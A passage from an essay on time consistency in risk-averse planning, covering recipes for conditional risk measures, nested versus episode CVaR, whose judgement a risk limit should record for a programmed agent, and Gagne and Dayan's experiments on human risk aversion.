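The third premise is the most practical one. If a risk measure is monotone and satisfies the recursion, solving backwards gives a time-consistent plan. Shapiro and Pichler also prove the converse, that every time-consistent optimal plan can be obtained by solving backwards. They interpret the nested value as the total premiums for an agent that buys insurance one stage at a time, which describes some firms well but not an operator who could insure the whole episode at once.

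Besides recursion, an agent can make the problem solvable by working backwards with its running loss or its remaining allowance in the state. Forcing consistency on an episode measure can make the computation harder. Forsyth's equilibrium plan took 7,152 seconds to compute on a desktop computer, and its result was less accurate than that of the precommitted plan, which took 548 seconds. The equilibrium calculation has to carry every possible threshold as an extra dimension, whereas the precommitted one solves a smaller problem for each of a few dozen thresholds.

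### A judge made to fit the plan

Shapiro and Pichler remarked that the right choice of later criteria could make any problem time consistent. In November 2026, Shapiro and Yan Li gave an explicit recipe in *Statistical robustness and time consistency in risk averse optimization*. Given a plan, they build conditional risk measures under which it is time consistent. For each alternative action, they find a set of outcomes in which the plan costs no more than the alternative. Within that set, they subtract the plan's cost and measure the risk of what is left. The new measure is the highest of these risks over all alternatives.

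Suppose a hold-up occurs on the congested road with probability 0.25 at either speed. Driving fast costs 20 with a hold-up and 4 without one, and driving slowly always costs 10. The measure that the recipe builds to justify driving fast counts only outcomes without a hold-up, where driving slowly costs 6 more, so the risk is 0 for driving fast and 6 for driving slowly. The measure built to justify driving slowly counts only outcomes with a hold-up, so the risk is 0 for driving slowly and 10 for driving fast. Each speed is optimal under its own measure, and driving fast would remain so even if the probability of a hold-up were 99%.

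The recipe's main condition is that no alternative has a lower cost than the plan in almost every outcome of a step. Shapiro and Li point out that the resulting measures depend on the plan and are not law invariant. The measures have two further problems as a safety standard. First, the plan's own risk is zero in every state, however dangerous, so comparing it with a limit is pointless. Second, the measures ignore how dangerous the next state is, because the plan's value is zero there too. An alternative with a slightly higher immediate cost that avoids a disaster later therefore still looks worse.

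Almost any plan is therefore time consistent if the later risk measures may be chosen to suit it. The requirement is a meaningful test only when the designer fixes those measures beforehand, for reasons that do not refer to the plan. "CVaR at the same level in every state" and "the same threshold throughout" are both rules of that kind, but they lead to different speeds in congestion, and time consistency does not determine which rule is right.

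### Whose judgement the limit records

The choice between those two rules depends on whose view of risk the specification is meant to record. The person who set the limit was considering all the episodes that might follow, while the agent in congestion faces only one of them, and part of the original risk has already been resolved.

For a programmed agent, I think the case for the person at the start is stronger. A human investor who refuses a planned gamble has changed their mind, and a plan that ignores this is unrealistic. But when software applies CVaR again in congestion and slows down, it is only applying the designer's formula for the whole drive to part of it. Rudloff and colleagues' premise still matters where other people can intervene, such as a passenger who takes the wheel or an operator who tightens the limit after bad news. A plan should allow for interventions that the designer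 can predict.

By the time the agent reaches a later state, it knows more about the facts, because it has seen the traffic and may have found errors in the model. So it is reasonable for the agent to update the probabilities and for the person to decide how much a bad tail matters. If the agent also resets the risk limit, it is again renewing its own allowance for risk.

This division does not suit every case. A bank's capital requirement applies again at each date, so the later judgement is part of the rule. A passenger never agreed to the limit. Forsyth's saver is 35 at the start and retires at 65, and it is not obvious that the younger self should bind the older one, who may have a family or an illness that the plan did not account for.

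To check whether a limit matches what its author wanted, a designer can describe states the agent may reach, including unlikely ones, and ask the author what the agent should do in them. If the author says the car should slow down in congestion, the episode limit was incomplete, and the designer should add a limit for that state. If the author accepts driving fast in congestion, the higher CVaR there is no reason to change the plan.

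### What people do

People who set limits may not have a settled view on this, and the evidence from their choices is thin. Gagne and Dayan reanalysed the two-step task, in which a participant makes two choices per trial for 200 trials. The first choice leads to one of two further pairs of options, with probabilities of 70% and 30%. The second yields a reward or nothing, and the probability of reward drifts over time. Gagne and Dayan's risk-averse model fitted better than the risk-neutral model for only a minority of participants, but it fitted slightly better on average, even after a penalty for its two extra parameters. Many in that minority had an estimated CVaR level below 0.2, which is strongly risk averse.

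Risk aversion also partly explained why participants often stick with an option that has stopped giving rewards, which looks like habit. In the simulations, a risk-neutral agent switched at trial 10, and increasingly risk-averse agents switched at trials 11, 12 and 13, because they knew less about the other option than about the current one. So the model's risk aversion includes a dislike of unknown odds, which differs from a dislike of rare large losses. The task is too short to show whether people keep to a plan, re-plan or nest.

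The companion paper *Catastrophe, Compounding & Consistency in Choice* (Gagne and Dayan, 2021) proposes tasks that could tell these apart. One is a walk across a grid, past a lava pit, to a goal on the far side. In the simulations, the nested agent climbs straight to the top of the grid before crossing. The precommitted agent passes closer to the pit early on, then keeps further away if it survives.

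Another task repeats a gamble that gains 1 with probability 0.9 and loses 1 with probability 0.1. At a CVaR level of 0.15, nested CVaR values each round at -0.33, and so four rounds at -1.33. Episode CVaR values the same four rounds at 1.25, because several losses in four rounds are unlikely. Someone who accepts four rounds as a package but refuses them one at a time is sensitive to how the experimenter divides the risk into steps. Gagne and Dayan suggest that some extreme risk aversion may come from viewing a decision as a long series of steps, and that encouraging people to consider the whole series at once might reduce it. If they are right, the limit a person states may depend on whether the designer asks about a single step or the whole episode.
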